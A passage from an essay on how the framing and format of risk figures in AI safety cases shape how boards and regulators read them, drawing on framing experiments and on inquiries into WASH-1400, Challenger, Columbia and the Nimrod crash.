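The format should also clear up the "at least" ambiguity. If the chance of no serious failure is at least 99.9% and the chance of a serious failure is at least 0.1%, both figures must be exact, because the two chances add up to 100%.

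The lost signal could matter more inside a company than between a company and its regulator. For example, an uneasy specialist drafting a risk report for Anthropic's executives might not want to object openly, but might write about failure instead of safety. An executive who knew the specialist well might notice. A required format would remove that hint. The specialist could still raise the concern directly, but Gigerenzer notes that doctors sometimes avoid explicit advice because they fear being sued or have only a gut feeling. Employees may have similar reasons to stay quiet.

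## What is the 0.1% a percentage of, and how certain is it?

A rule that made developers print "99.9% safe" beside "a 0.1% chance of serious failure" would still let them choose whether to count the risk per request or per year, whether to write it as a percentage or as a number of cases, and what to compare it with. They could also leave out how likely the estimate is to be wrong. In some experiments, these choices affected readers at least as much as positive or negative wording usually does. Several of the choices also change the figure itself, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more.

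### Per request, per year or per fleet

Every probability has a reference class, the unit over which it is counted, such as a request, a system or a year. Suppose a regulator licenses 20 AI systems, each with an independent 0.1% chance of serious failure each year. Over five years, or 100 system-years, the chance of at least one serious failure is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Each developer can still truthfully report that its own system has a 0.1% chance of serious failure per year, or a 99.9% chance of none.

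The systems may not be independent. If all 20 run on the same underlying model, one flaw could make them all fail in the same year. If they always failed together, the chance of any failure over the five years would be only 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%, but a failure would affect all 20 systems. The expected number of system failures is about 0.1 whether or not the systems are independent.

A developer can also make the risk look much smaller by stating it per request. If a model handles a million requests a day, a 0.1% yearly risk spread evenly over them is about one failure in 365 billion requests, or "99.9999999997% safe" per request. A reader can also mistake a per-request figure for a yearly one, and miss that a model failing on 0.1% of a million daily requests fails a thousand times a day.

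Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), used this kind of arithmetic to explain why so few Americans wore seat belts. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident is 1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000, or about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%. Slovic and colleagues thought it was partly reasonable both for a driver to see a negligible risk in today's trip and for a safety official to see many preventable deaths across the whole population.

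They then showed each of 79 people, mostly students, one of the two sets of figures. In the per-trip group, 4 of the 41 people (about 10%) expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, whereas 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. They also told the per-trip group that seat belts were "just not necessary" and the lifetime group that seat belts were "quite important", so some of the difference may be due to this advice.

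*Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials* (Schwalm and Slovic, 1982), a larger study, tested television and radio messages about lifetime risk on 285 people. Of those who received both kinds of message, 31% reported an increase in seat belt use, compared with 6% of those who received none. The researchers also observed participants' seat belt use, which rose sharply during the experiment, but they could not attribute the rise to any particular message. The evidence that presenting risk over a longer period changes behavior is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes what people say.

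A longer period might matter partly because people stop paying attention to very small risks. Slovic and colleagues describe a farm management game in which players could insure against five hazards, each with a $500 premium and an expected loss of about $495. While 73% of players insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm. Prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities, predicts the reverse. If directors behave like these players, they may dismiss a risk of 0.1% a year but worry about 9.5% over the life of a licensing scheme.

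The right period depends on the decision and is not always the longer one. A board that will replace a model in six months has good reason to ask about the risk over those six months, while a regulator whose rule will cover every system for years needs the total risk across all those systems and years.

### Percentages and counts

In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judge whether a patient will harm someone after leaving a mental hospital. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied.

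The most striking result from this research appears in Slovic's (2007) review *The affect heuristic*. Among clinicians who read another expert's estimate that 20 out of every 100 patients like "Mr. Jones" would commit an act of violence, 41% would have refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read that such patients had a 20% chance of committing one. Both versions name the bad outcome and give the same probability, so a two-frame format would not remove the difference. The 20-point gap is also larger than the roughly 12 points implied by an average attribute-framing effect, although reviewers tend to choose strong examples.

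In unpublished follow-up studies, people given the percentage thought of one man who would probably harm nobody, while those given the count pictured violent patients. Readers of a count seem to focus on the number of victims and neglect the size of the group. In an experiment by Yamagishi, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14% of the population, though the first is about half as deadly.

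The effect may depend on what readers can easily picture. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a survey of 226 clinical psychologists, found that counts made only those who worked in forensic facilities more cautious. These clinicians presumably knew the most about violent patients, so their expertise did not prevent the effect. A director who has lived through a major security breach might react more strongly to "one in 1,000" than a colleague who hasn't, but this is a guess.

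An AI developer would also find it awkward to write the risk as a count. Clinicians can at least imagine 100 patients like Mr. Jones, but nobody has deployed 1,000 models like the one before the board. A board that reads "one in every 1,000 models like this one" has reason to ask which models count as similar. That may be an advantage, since "0.1%" depends on the same judgment but makes it easier to overlook.

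Developers can also vary the denominator, for example by writing "10 in 10,000" instead of "1 in 1,000". *Communicating risks and benefits to cardiology patients* (Recchia and Freeman, 2020) advises doctors to keep the denominator the same throughout a comparison. In its surveys of more than 12,000 people in 12 countries, one in six could not pick the biggest risk from 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. According to *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, about 61% of cancer outpatients understood a risk written like "3 out of every 10 people", but only 36% understood "50 out of 1000". Most directors are probably better with numbers than the people in these studies, but they also read quickly.

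The answer format can change the estimate itself, not just how it is reported. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found that clinicians gave lower probabilities when the answer scale offered more options at the low end, and that teaching them how to make such judgments did not remove the effect. The clinicians also gave lower estimates when they answered in counts rather than probabilities. METR raised a similar concern when it objected to the coarse answer options in Anthropic's staff survey.

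### A tenfold cut or 0.09 percentage points

Suppose a new safeguard cuts the yearly chance of serious failure from 0.1% to 0.01%. The absolute reduction is 0.09 percentage points. The reduction relative to the starting risk is 0.09 / 0.1 = 90%. As with the survival figures in the lung cancer problem, a large difference in risk can look slight when it is stated as the chance of avoiding failure. That chance rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, which is the same absolute change but a relative increase of only 0.09 / 99.9, or about 0.09%.

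Medical writers also choose between relative and absolute figures. In a trial by Perneger and Agoritsas, doctors and patients rated a new drug more favorably when they read the relative reduction in deaths. A board can't judge from the relative figure alone whether a safeguard is worth its price. If a serious failure costs 10,000 units, cutting the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.01% saves an average of 0.0009 × 10,000 = 9 units a year. Cutting it from 10% to 1% is also a 90% reduction, but it saves 900 units a year.

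The absolute figure can also mislead if it covers only one system for one year. Over the regulator's 100 system-years, the safeguard would lower the chance of at least one serious failure from 9.5% to about 1%.

Industrial safety engineers routinely translate between these descriptions. An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant does nothing until something goes wrong, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. They can state the same performance as availability, which is one minus that probability, or as a risk reduction factor, which is one divided by it. A shutdown system with a factor of 1,000 reduces the frequency of an accident from once every ten years to once every 10,000 years.

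| Scale | Original system | Improved system | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 99.9% | 99.99% | Up 0.09 percentage points |
| Probability of failure on demand | 0.1% | 0.01% | Down 90% |
| Risk reduction factor | 1,000 | 10,000 | Ten times higher |

The international standard IEC 61508 groups such systems into four levels, each covering a tenfold range of failure probability, so the improvement in the table is one full level. An AI developer could use the risk reduction factor too, but "our safeguards cut the risk a thousandfold" is of little use to a board that does not know what the risk would be without them.

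Without a comparison, a high percentage sounds good almost regardless of what it measures. In another unpublished study in Slovic's review, people rated their support for an airport safety measure from 0 to 20. A measure that would save 150 lives scored 10.4 on average, while one that would save 98% of 150 lives scored 13.6, although 98% of 150 is only 147. Even saving 85% of the 150 scored slightly higher than saving them all. Most people don't know whether 150 lives is a lot for such a measure, but they can see that 98%, like the figure in "99.9% safe", is close to the maximum.

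Seeing two options together can correct this. Slovic describes an experiment by Hsee with two secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary were willing to pay more for the undamaged one, but people who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one. By analogy, a board that sees only "99.9% safe" may be satisfied, while one that also sees 99.99% for the previous model can work out that the new one is ten times as risky.

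### How readers interpret "low" and "rare"

Developers mostly use words rather than numbers, and readers attach very different probabilities to the same word. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how ordinary people interpret such terms. People took "rare" to mean 10% on average, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 80%. "Unlikely" averaged about 18%, with answers from 0 to 85%.

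The European Commission's guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. The average reader's estimate of 10% is at least a hundred times higher. In two large studies of these labels, about 70% of people gave a figure outside the official range, and they made more mistakes with the terms for rarer events. A company that published a glossary defining "very low" could not assume directors would read the phrase that way.

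These results also suggest that words don't always make a risk sound small. Recchia and Freeman cite a study in which patients who read that pancreatitis was a "rare" complication of a cholesterol drug overestimated its frequency by a factor of 450, and thought worse of the drug than patients who got the number. A developer that writes "unlikely" instead of "0.1%" to avoid alarming its board may alarm it more.

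Andreadis and colleagues covered only laypeople, but professionals also interpret risk labels differently. Assessors in prisons and courts usually rate an offender's risk as low, moderate or high. Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders* reports that assessors mean different things by these labels, and that decision-makers draw different conclusions from the same report. *Improving Our Risk Communication* adds that the shared vocabulary makes these assessments look standardized when they are not. METR and Anthropic could likewise agree on "low" while having different probabilities in mind.

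Readers who know the number still have to decide whether to call it low or high. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, patients often regard a 20% or higher chance of breaking a bone as low or intermediate, although doctors treat it as high. Calling a risk "low" combines an estimate with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and the board is supposed to make that judgment itself.

Like AI companies, official bodies often describe risk in words rather than numbers. When the European Commission examined a set of official opinions on risk, it found a large variety of phrases and very few quantitative estimates of harm. In one assessment of a fungal toxin in animal feed, experts advising the European Food Safety Authority called the health risk "low" for sheep, dogs, pigs and fish and "extremely low" for poultry. Those terms don't show how much lower the risk is for poultry.

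EFSA also advises its communicators to make clear whether a probability refers to a numerical estimate or to a qualitative conclusion. "We are 95% certain that the risk is low" refers to a conclusion. It means there is a 5% chance that the risk isn't low, not that the risk itself is 5%. A board should want to know how high the risk would be if it isn't low.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

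The 0.1% in a safety case is usually the risk if the argument is sound. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point out that regulators sometimes approve aircraft and other critical systems on careful arguments that later prove wrong. An assumption may be false, or the developer may have overlooked a hazard. They propose including the chance that the argument is wrong in the risk figure.

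Let q_L be the highest probability of an accident if the argument is sound, p_L the probability that it is sound, and q_H the highest plausible probability of an accident if it is not. The overall probability of an accident is then at most

p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H.

For the AI model, suppose there is a 95% chance that the argument is sound and the yearly risk is 0.1%, and a 5% chance that it is unsound and the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595%, about six times the figure in the safety case. More than four-fifths of the overall risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

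Bishop and colleagues' own example is more extreme. If engineers are 99% sure that an aircraft's chance of a catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per flight, but think it could be one in 1,000 if they are wrong, the formula gives about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original claim.

The formula also shows which improvements would help most:

| Change to the safety case | Risk if sound | Chance that it is unsound | Risk if unsound | Overall risk |
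|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 0.60% |
| The main claim becomes ten times stronger | 0.01% | 5% | 10% | 0.51% |
| Further review halves the doubt | 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% | 0.35% |
| A backup argument limits the damage | 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 0.15% |

Going from 99.9% to 99.99% safe cuts the stated risk tenfold but barely lowers the overall risk. In the slides for their talk, Bishop and colleagues recommend backup arguments, which make a more modest claim with more confidence. For example, a developer might argue that even if its tests missed something, the model has access to too few systems to cause a serious failure often.

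Doubt about the argument also changes how risks combine across systems. Suppose all 20 of the regulator's systems rely on the same argument. If it is sound, the chance of at least one serious failure in five years is 9.5%, and if it is unsound, a failure is almost certain. With a 5% chance that it is unsound, the overall chance is 0.95 × 9.5% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 14%. A regulator that treated the 0.6% as an independent risk for each system would get 45%. The expected number of failures is about 0.6 in both calculations, but when the systems share an argument, most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound, in which case the regulator should expect about ten failures.

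Operating experience can reduce the doubt, because a system with a 10% yearly risk would probably fail fairly soon. After 20 system-years without a serious failure, Bayes' theorem raises the chance that the argument is sound from 95% to about 99.4%, and the overall risk falls to 0.16%. Bishop and colleagues warn that this is slightly too optimistic. A system with a 5% yearly risk is much more likely than one with a 10% risk to run for 20 years without a serious failure, so assuming 5% for the unsound case now gives a higher overall risk, 0.19%.

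They favor introducing new systems in small numbers and monitoring them closely. AI developers can do this too, but they often replace or update a model within months, and it is unclear how much the old model's record should count for the new one.

The method's weak point is that somebody has to supply the 5% and the 10%, and those numbers could easily be guesses that look like measurements. Bishop and colleagues suggest studying how often safety claims in an industry have been wrong, and how badly, but frontier AI has only a short record of safety cases to study. An unsound argument also doesn't make a system dangerous, as METR recognized when it accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating while rejecting the evidence for it.

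Leaving them out amounts to assuming that there is no doubt, which is a worse guess. Bishop and colleagues think people do this partly because it is simpler and partly because of commercial and political pressure. They also think people can accept that "safe" means accidents are improbable, but are uneasy about being unsure of the probability itself. Stating the figure both ways, as 0.1% and 99.9%, does not show how uncertain it is. Because the two numbers add up to 100%, readers may even become more confident that the figure is exact.

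### How bad is a "serious failure"?

Risk includes severity as well as probability, and "serious failure" covers a wide range of harm. Recchia and Freeman criticize the word "bleeding" for the same reason, since it could mean a paper cut or severe blood loss. They also recommend saying how long the harm lasts. Several women they interviewed after breast cancer treatment had known the side effects could be very severe but had not realized they could be long-term.

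A single figure of 0.1% can hide which outcome accounts for most of the expected loss. Suppose it consists of a 0.09% chance of an outage that costs $10 million and a 0.01% chance of an attack on infrastructure that costs $10 billion. The outage contributes 0.0009 × $10 million = $9,000 to the expected yearly loss, and the attack contributes 0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million. The outage therefore makes up 90% of the probability but less than 1% of the expected loss. A board would need a separate probability for each level of harm to see this.

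Describing the harm too vividly can make people less sensitive to its probability. Slovic cites work by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people's feelings about an emotionally powerful outcome hardly changed when its probability fell from 99% to 1%. Experts may have a milder form of this problem. Members of the British Toxicological Society rated 30 chemicals as good or bad, then judged the risk from an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would start to concern a regulator. The risks at such low exposures should all have been about equally small, but 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to give higher risks to the chemicals they disliked.

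Recchia and Freeman likewise warn that people who picture a bad outcome tend to overestimate its probability. A director absorbed in the story of a disaster may no longer care whether its chance is 0.1% or 0.01%, so plain figures for the likely deaths, cost and duration in a safety case would probably serve a board better than a narrative.

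## Has the presentation of risk misled decision-makers in engineering?

Official inquiries into a reactor safety study, two lost space shuttles and a British military aircraft all criticized how engineers or managers had presented a risk. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, these cases involve professionals making real decisions. But the readers usually lacked important facts or had wrong ones, so the cases are better evidence about omission and poor analysis than about the choice between wordings such as "99.9% safe" and "a 0.1% chance of serious failure".

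### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help it advise Congress on extending the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability. The study took three years and cost about $4 million. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over by then, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400.

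The study put the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors the US expected to have by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The Executive Summary gave these figures only after a much smaller one, the one in five billion chance per year that an accident would kill a person living near a reactor. A table listed this alongside the one in 4,000 chance of dying in a motor accident.

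A footnote explained that the graphs of "fatalities" counted only people who would die soon after an accident. A table later in the same summary gave about 170 extra cancers a year for an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor per year. If that rate lasted 30 years, the total would be about 5,100 cancers. The study estimated that fewer than ten people would die soon after such an accident, and only they would appear in the graphs. The summary added that the cancers would be hard to detect among the 17,000 that normally occur each year in a population of that size. A 1% increase would indeed be hard to detect, but the extra cancers would still occur.

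After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, the NRC appointed seven experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reported that people commenting on the draft had often asked for "fatalities" to be relabeled "early fatalities". The reviewers called the study team's failure to respond "egregious". They also found that the team had written the summary in a soothing tone for the general public, although policy makers read it more than any other part of the study.

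Some of the faults were in the analysis. The notes to the graphs gave the uncertainty in the accident probabilities as a factor of five in either direction. Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the true uncertainty was much larger. They also found an error in the study team's assurance to critics that radioactive strontium leaking into a river would stay well below the permitted level. When they redid the calculation with the study's own numbers, they got ten times the permitted level.

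The team had also left out a section on how well inspectors checked the quality of reactors. One of its members defended the omission, arguing that opponents of nuclear power could have misused the facts "in damaging ways". The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, alleged dishonesty. Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge, although one of the seven reviewers dissociated himself from that part of the review.

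In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC also stopped treating the study's overall estimate of accident risk as reliable. Its staff had to attach the critical review to every copy they sent out and mention the wide uncertainty whenever they used the results to compare nuclear power with other risks. The NRC did not order a rewrite, and it kept the study's method, which now plays a major role in regulation, according to NRC guidance.

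It is hard to name a decision that the summary changed. Lewis and colleagues said people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, but they did not identify any license that the NRC would have refused without it. Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act two months after the study came out, but might have done so anyway.

The summary may have done more harm by drawing attention away from the rest of the study. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was neglecting one of the study's most useful findings, that small leaks of cooling water and human error contributed substantially to the risk. Two months after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

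### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

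Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight. The engineers' estimate implied a chance of at least one loss in 25 flights of 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%, while the managers' estimate implied about 0.025%, or one in 4,000. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

The difference between one in 100 and one in 100,000 is a factual disagreement. Calling the shuttle "99.999% safe" would have repeated the managers' error in positive terms. Feynman did find one phrase ambiguous, however. NASA officials had argued that, because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

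Officials also misused the term "safety factor". On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Engineers use a safety factor to describe spare strength in a part that is working as designed, so "a safety factor of three", unlike "eroded by a third", wrongly implied that the design was sound.

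The immediate reason for the launch was a reversal the evening before by Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters. Its engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, because they feared the O-rings would not seal properly in the cold. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after NASA managers challenged it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that a review normally required proof that a launch was safe, but this time the engineers were expected to prove it was unsafe.

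This switch in the burden of proof can reverse a decision even when the evidence and the wording stay the same. Suppose the engineers thought there was a 30% chance that the seals would fail. That would be easily enough to stop the launch if NASA required 99% confidence that it was safe, but not nearly enough if the engineers had to prove that the seals would fail.

The engineers' evidence also looked weaker than it was, because the discussion of temperature covered only the flights with O-ring damage. Some of those launches had been cold and some warm, so no pattern was obvious. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) /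 (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about one in 300.

The senior NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch, or about the recent trouble with the O-rings. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known. The main fault was therefore that the managers between the engineers and these officials did not pass the information on.

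### The Columbia slides

On January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam fell from the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers spent the following days assessing whether Columbia could return safely. The shuttle broke up on reentry on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) reprints one of the engineers' slides, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", with a critique by the information designer Edward Tufte. The engineers used "conservatism" to mean that their computer model had overestimated the damage to the shuttle's protective tiles in past tests. They noted in small type at the bottom that the piece of foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with three cubic inches in the tests. The model had therefore overestimated the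 damage only for pieces 640 times smaller.

The slide contained everything a careful reader needed, so the fault was in its emphasis. The board thought a senior manager could easily have read it without realizing that lives were in danger. It also criticized NASA's habit of using briefing slides instead of technical papers.

However, the mission managers who had to decide what to do heard a short oral summary rather than relying on that slide. The board found that the summary omitted the engineers' assumptions and uncertainties. As with Challenger, warnings were left out as information moved up the management chain.

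The engineers had also asked for images of the wing in orbit, and managers had refused. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe to get the images, but needed the images to prove it. A clearer slide would not have given them that evidence. It would also still have been about the tiles, when the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the wing's front edge.

### The Nimrod safety case

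Of the four cases, the Nimrod case is the most similar to the approval of an AI system, because a supplier prepared the safety case and a customer accepted it. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire-suppression system.

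The manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 on a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The hazard that later destroyed the aircraft was among these. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the customer the impression that the work was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the customer signed off the safety case "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

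At the meetings, the customer did not learn what share of the hazards BAE Systems had closed or left open. Either figure would have shown that the work was unfinished, so the fault there was omission. But the customer's project team also had the written reports, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not read them carefully. The team later rated the fire hazard as "tolerable" without an adequate basis. This was a wrong risk rating, not just a misleading description.

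Nearly everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. That assumption explains why the people looking for hazards did not search harder and why the customer did not ask how many hazards remained.

### The proposal for "Risk Cases"

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind people that they are "about managing risk, not assuming safety". His concern was mainly with the people who wrote military safety cases. They tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so they usually gave the answer the customer wanted. They also treated trivial and catastrophic hazards with equal attention.

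The diagrams that engineers use to set out a safety case can encourage the writer to assume that the system is safe. They often put that claim at the top and arrange all the evidence underneath, which Haddon-Cave warned could become self-fulfilling. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, had advised the inquiry that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", because no system is absolutely safe. Their wording makes a more modest claim, so it changes more than the framing. But it is still a positive statement, and a writer in a hurry could assume it just as easily.

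Besides the new name, Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write the documents themselves, with help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He wanted each document to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. If safety improved after a reform like this, nobody could tell how much the name had contributed.

The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave said in his 2013 speech *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*. The name did not catch on. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up after the review, requires an "Air System Safety Case". Haddon-Cave himself mostly used the old term in a 2017 speech and described safety cases as "here to stay".

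The reasoning behind the name has lasted better. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, quotes it and calls the core of a safety case, which shows how developers have dealt with each hazard, the "risk argument". Hawkins separates this from the reasons for trusting the evidence so that readers don't lose sight of the hazards. But Hawkins also finds that many authors still look mainly for evidence that a system is safe, or write the safety case only after the system is finished, and proposes that they challenge each claim as they write it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a different name would have changed these habits.

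### Would better wording have prevented the accidents?

The table sets out how the information failed in each case.

| Case | What somebody knew | What reached the decision-makers | Who decided | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | A severe accident could cause thousands of later cancers | Graphs of early deaths with the label "fatalities" | The NRC and Congress, but no single decision | Emphasis, and uncertainty ranges that were too narrow |
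| Challenger | Cold launches had damaged the O-rings | Neither the recent damage nor Thiokol's first advice | Senior NASA officials | Omission, and managers' estimates that were far too low |
| Columbia | The foam was 640 times larger than in the tests | A short oral summary without the uncertainties | NASA's mission managers | Emphasis on the slide, then omission |
| Nimrod | BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open | An impression that the work was complete | The Ministry of Defence project team | Omission, and a wrong risk rating |

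The main fault in these cases was never a choice between two equivalent wordings. Presentation of any kind may well have been a secondary problem. Thiokol's engineers gave their advice in plain terms, and their managers overruled it. The Rogers Commission devoted a chapter of its report to the pressure that NASA's crowded launch schedule put on the program. Feynman added that the standards in NASA's flight reviews had gradually become less strict, as each successful flight made the next seem safer.

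Haddon-Cave likewise traced the loss of the Nimrod to design flaws from the 1960s onwards, years of fuel leaks that people had come to see as normal, an aging fleet and budget cuts. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a summary of the inquiry's findings, lists twelve causes that the Nimrod and Columbia accidents had in common. One is "PowerPoint engineering". Better slides would not have removed the others, which include organizational turmoil, staff cuts and the risks of outsourcing.

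This argument is persuasive about wording but goes too far if it treats presentation as harmless. The Challenger commission judged that officials would probably have stopped the launch if the right facts had reached them, even with the same schedule pressure. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have saved the Nimrod. Poor presentation can also hide poor analysis from the people whose job is to catch it. Lewis and colleagues found that the Reactor Safety Study was very hard to follow, which severely hindered many attempts to check its calculations.

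Inquiries are also a biased sample, because governments rarely investigate decisions that turned out well. NASA held similar reviews before the 24 flights that preceded Challenger, and all of those crews returned safely. Nobody has counted how often a reassuring summary led to no harm, or how often a blunt one failed to prevent an accident. Even such a count could not isolate the effect of wording, because in each accident there was no comparison group that read the other version.

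Requiring both frames would have corrected few of these faults. The Reactor Safety Study could have printed "a one in five billion chance of being killed" beside "a 99.99999998% chance of not being killed" and still left the cancers out of the graphs. NASA's managers could have reported both 0.001% and 99.999%, and both figures would have been wrong. The Nimrod handover is the most likely exception, because a rule that made BAE Systems state how many hazards it had closed and how many it had left open would have forced it to reveal the 40%. But the rule would have worked because it required a number, and either number alone would have been enough.

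## Does showing both frames remove the effect?

Showing people both frames usually weakens the effect of wording but doesn't reliably remove it, and the order of the frames can still matter. In one trial, people who read both frames answered much like those who had read only the negative frame, while in two others they answered more like those who had read only the positive frame. A statement that contains both frames is therefore not automatically neutral.

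The people in these experiments were doctors, patients, medical students, rail passengers, prospective jurors and online volunteers. Nobody seems to have tested both frames together on directors or safety regulators, or with a risk as small as 0.1%.

### Both figures in words

In *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, Gamliel and Kreiner (2013) asked 155 people at an Israeli train station to imagine that a young acquaintance was considering a driving instructor. One group read that 85% of the instructor's students pass their test the first time, and another read that 15% fail. Two more groups read both figures, one with the pass rate first and the other with the failure rate first. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale whether they would recommend the instructor.

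Among people who read one figure, the positive frame produced better ratings (effect size d = 0.62). Among people who read both, those who saw the pass rate first gave better ratings than those who saw it second (d = 0.52). Both of these groups had the same information, so the difference between them was purely an order effect.

By the conversion used earlier, an effect of 0.52 in an evenly divided population would mean about 63% acceptance when the good figure comes first and 37% when the bad one does. If directors reacted the same way, a developer could comply with a two-frame rule and keep most of the advantage by opening with "99.9% safe".

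A larger experiment had a much more encouraging result. Kreiner and Gamliel, in *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants evaluated beef described as 80% lean or 20% fat, and a basketball player described as making 70% or missing 30% of his free throws. Some read the descriptions and others heard them. Giving both figures reduced the effect from 0.93 to 0.16 in writing and from 1.18 to 0.09 in speech. Listeners can't go back to check a figure, so the result in speech is a little reassuring for boards that rely on oral briefings.

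Kreiner and Gamliel describe this as a replication of the 2013 work. But in 2013 the effect disappeared only in an experiment that used charts, and adding the second figure in words made almost no difference.

Chance alone could explain the difference between the two experiments' results. The 2013 experiment had only about 40 people in each group, so its estimate of the reduction, 0.62 − 0.52 = 0.10, has a margin of error of about 0.64 either way. The second figure could have done nothing or removed most of the effect. In the later experiment, the reduction in writing was 0.77, with a margin of about 0.55, so the two ranges overlap a good deal.

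Averaging the three comparisons, with more weight for the more precise ones, gives an effect of about 0.91 when people see one frame and 0.24 when they see both. The 0.24 has a margin of error about as large, so the true order effect could be close to zero or nearly 0.5. This average is rough because the experiments asked about different things, but it is a better estimate than either study alone.

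The materials may also matter. The passengers answered one question about recommending an instructor to someone they knew, while the online participants evaluated two unrelated things and the researchers combined their answers. The passengers, who filled in a paper form on a station platform, may also have read the second figure less carefully than the online participants, who were paid. If so, a director who skims a long board pack might behave more like the passengers.

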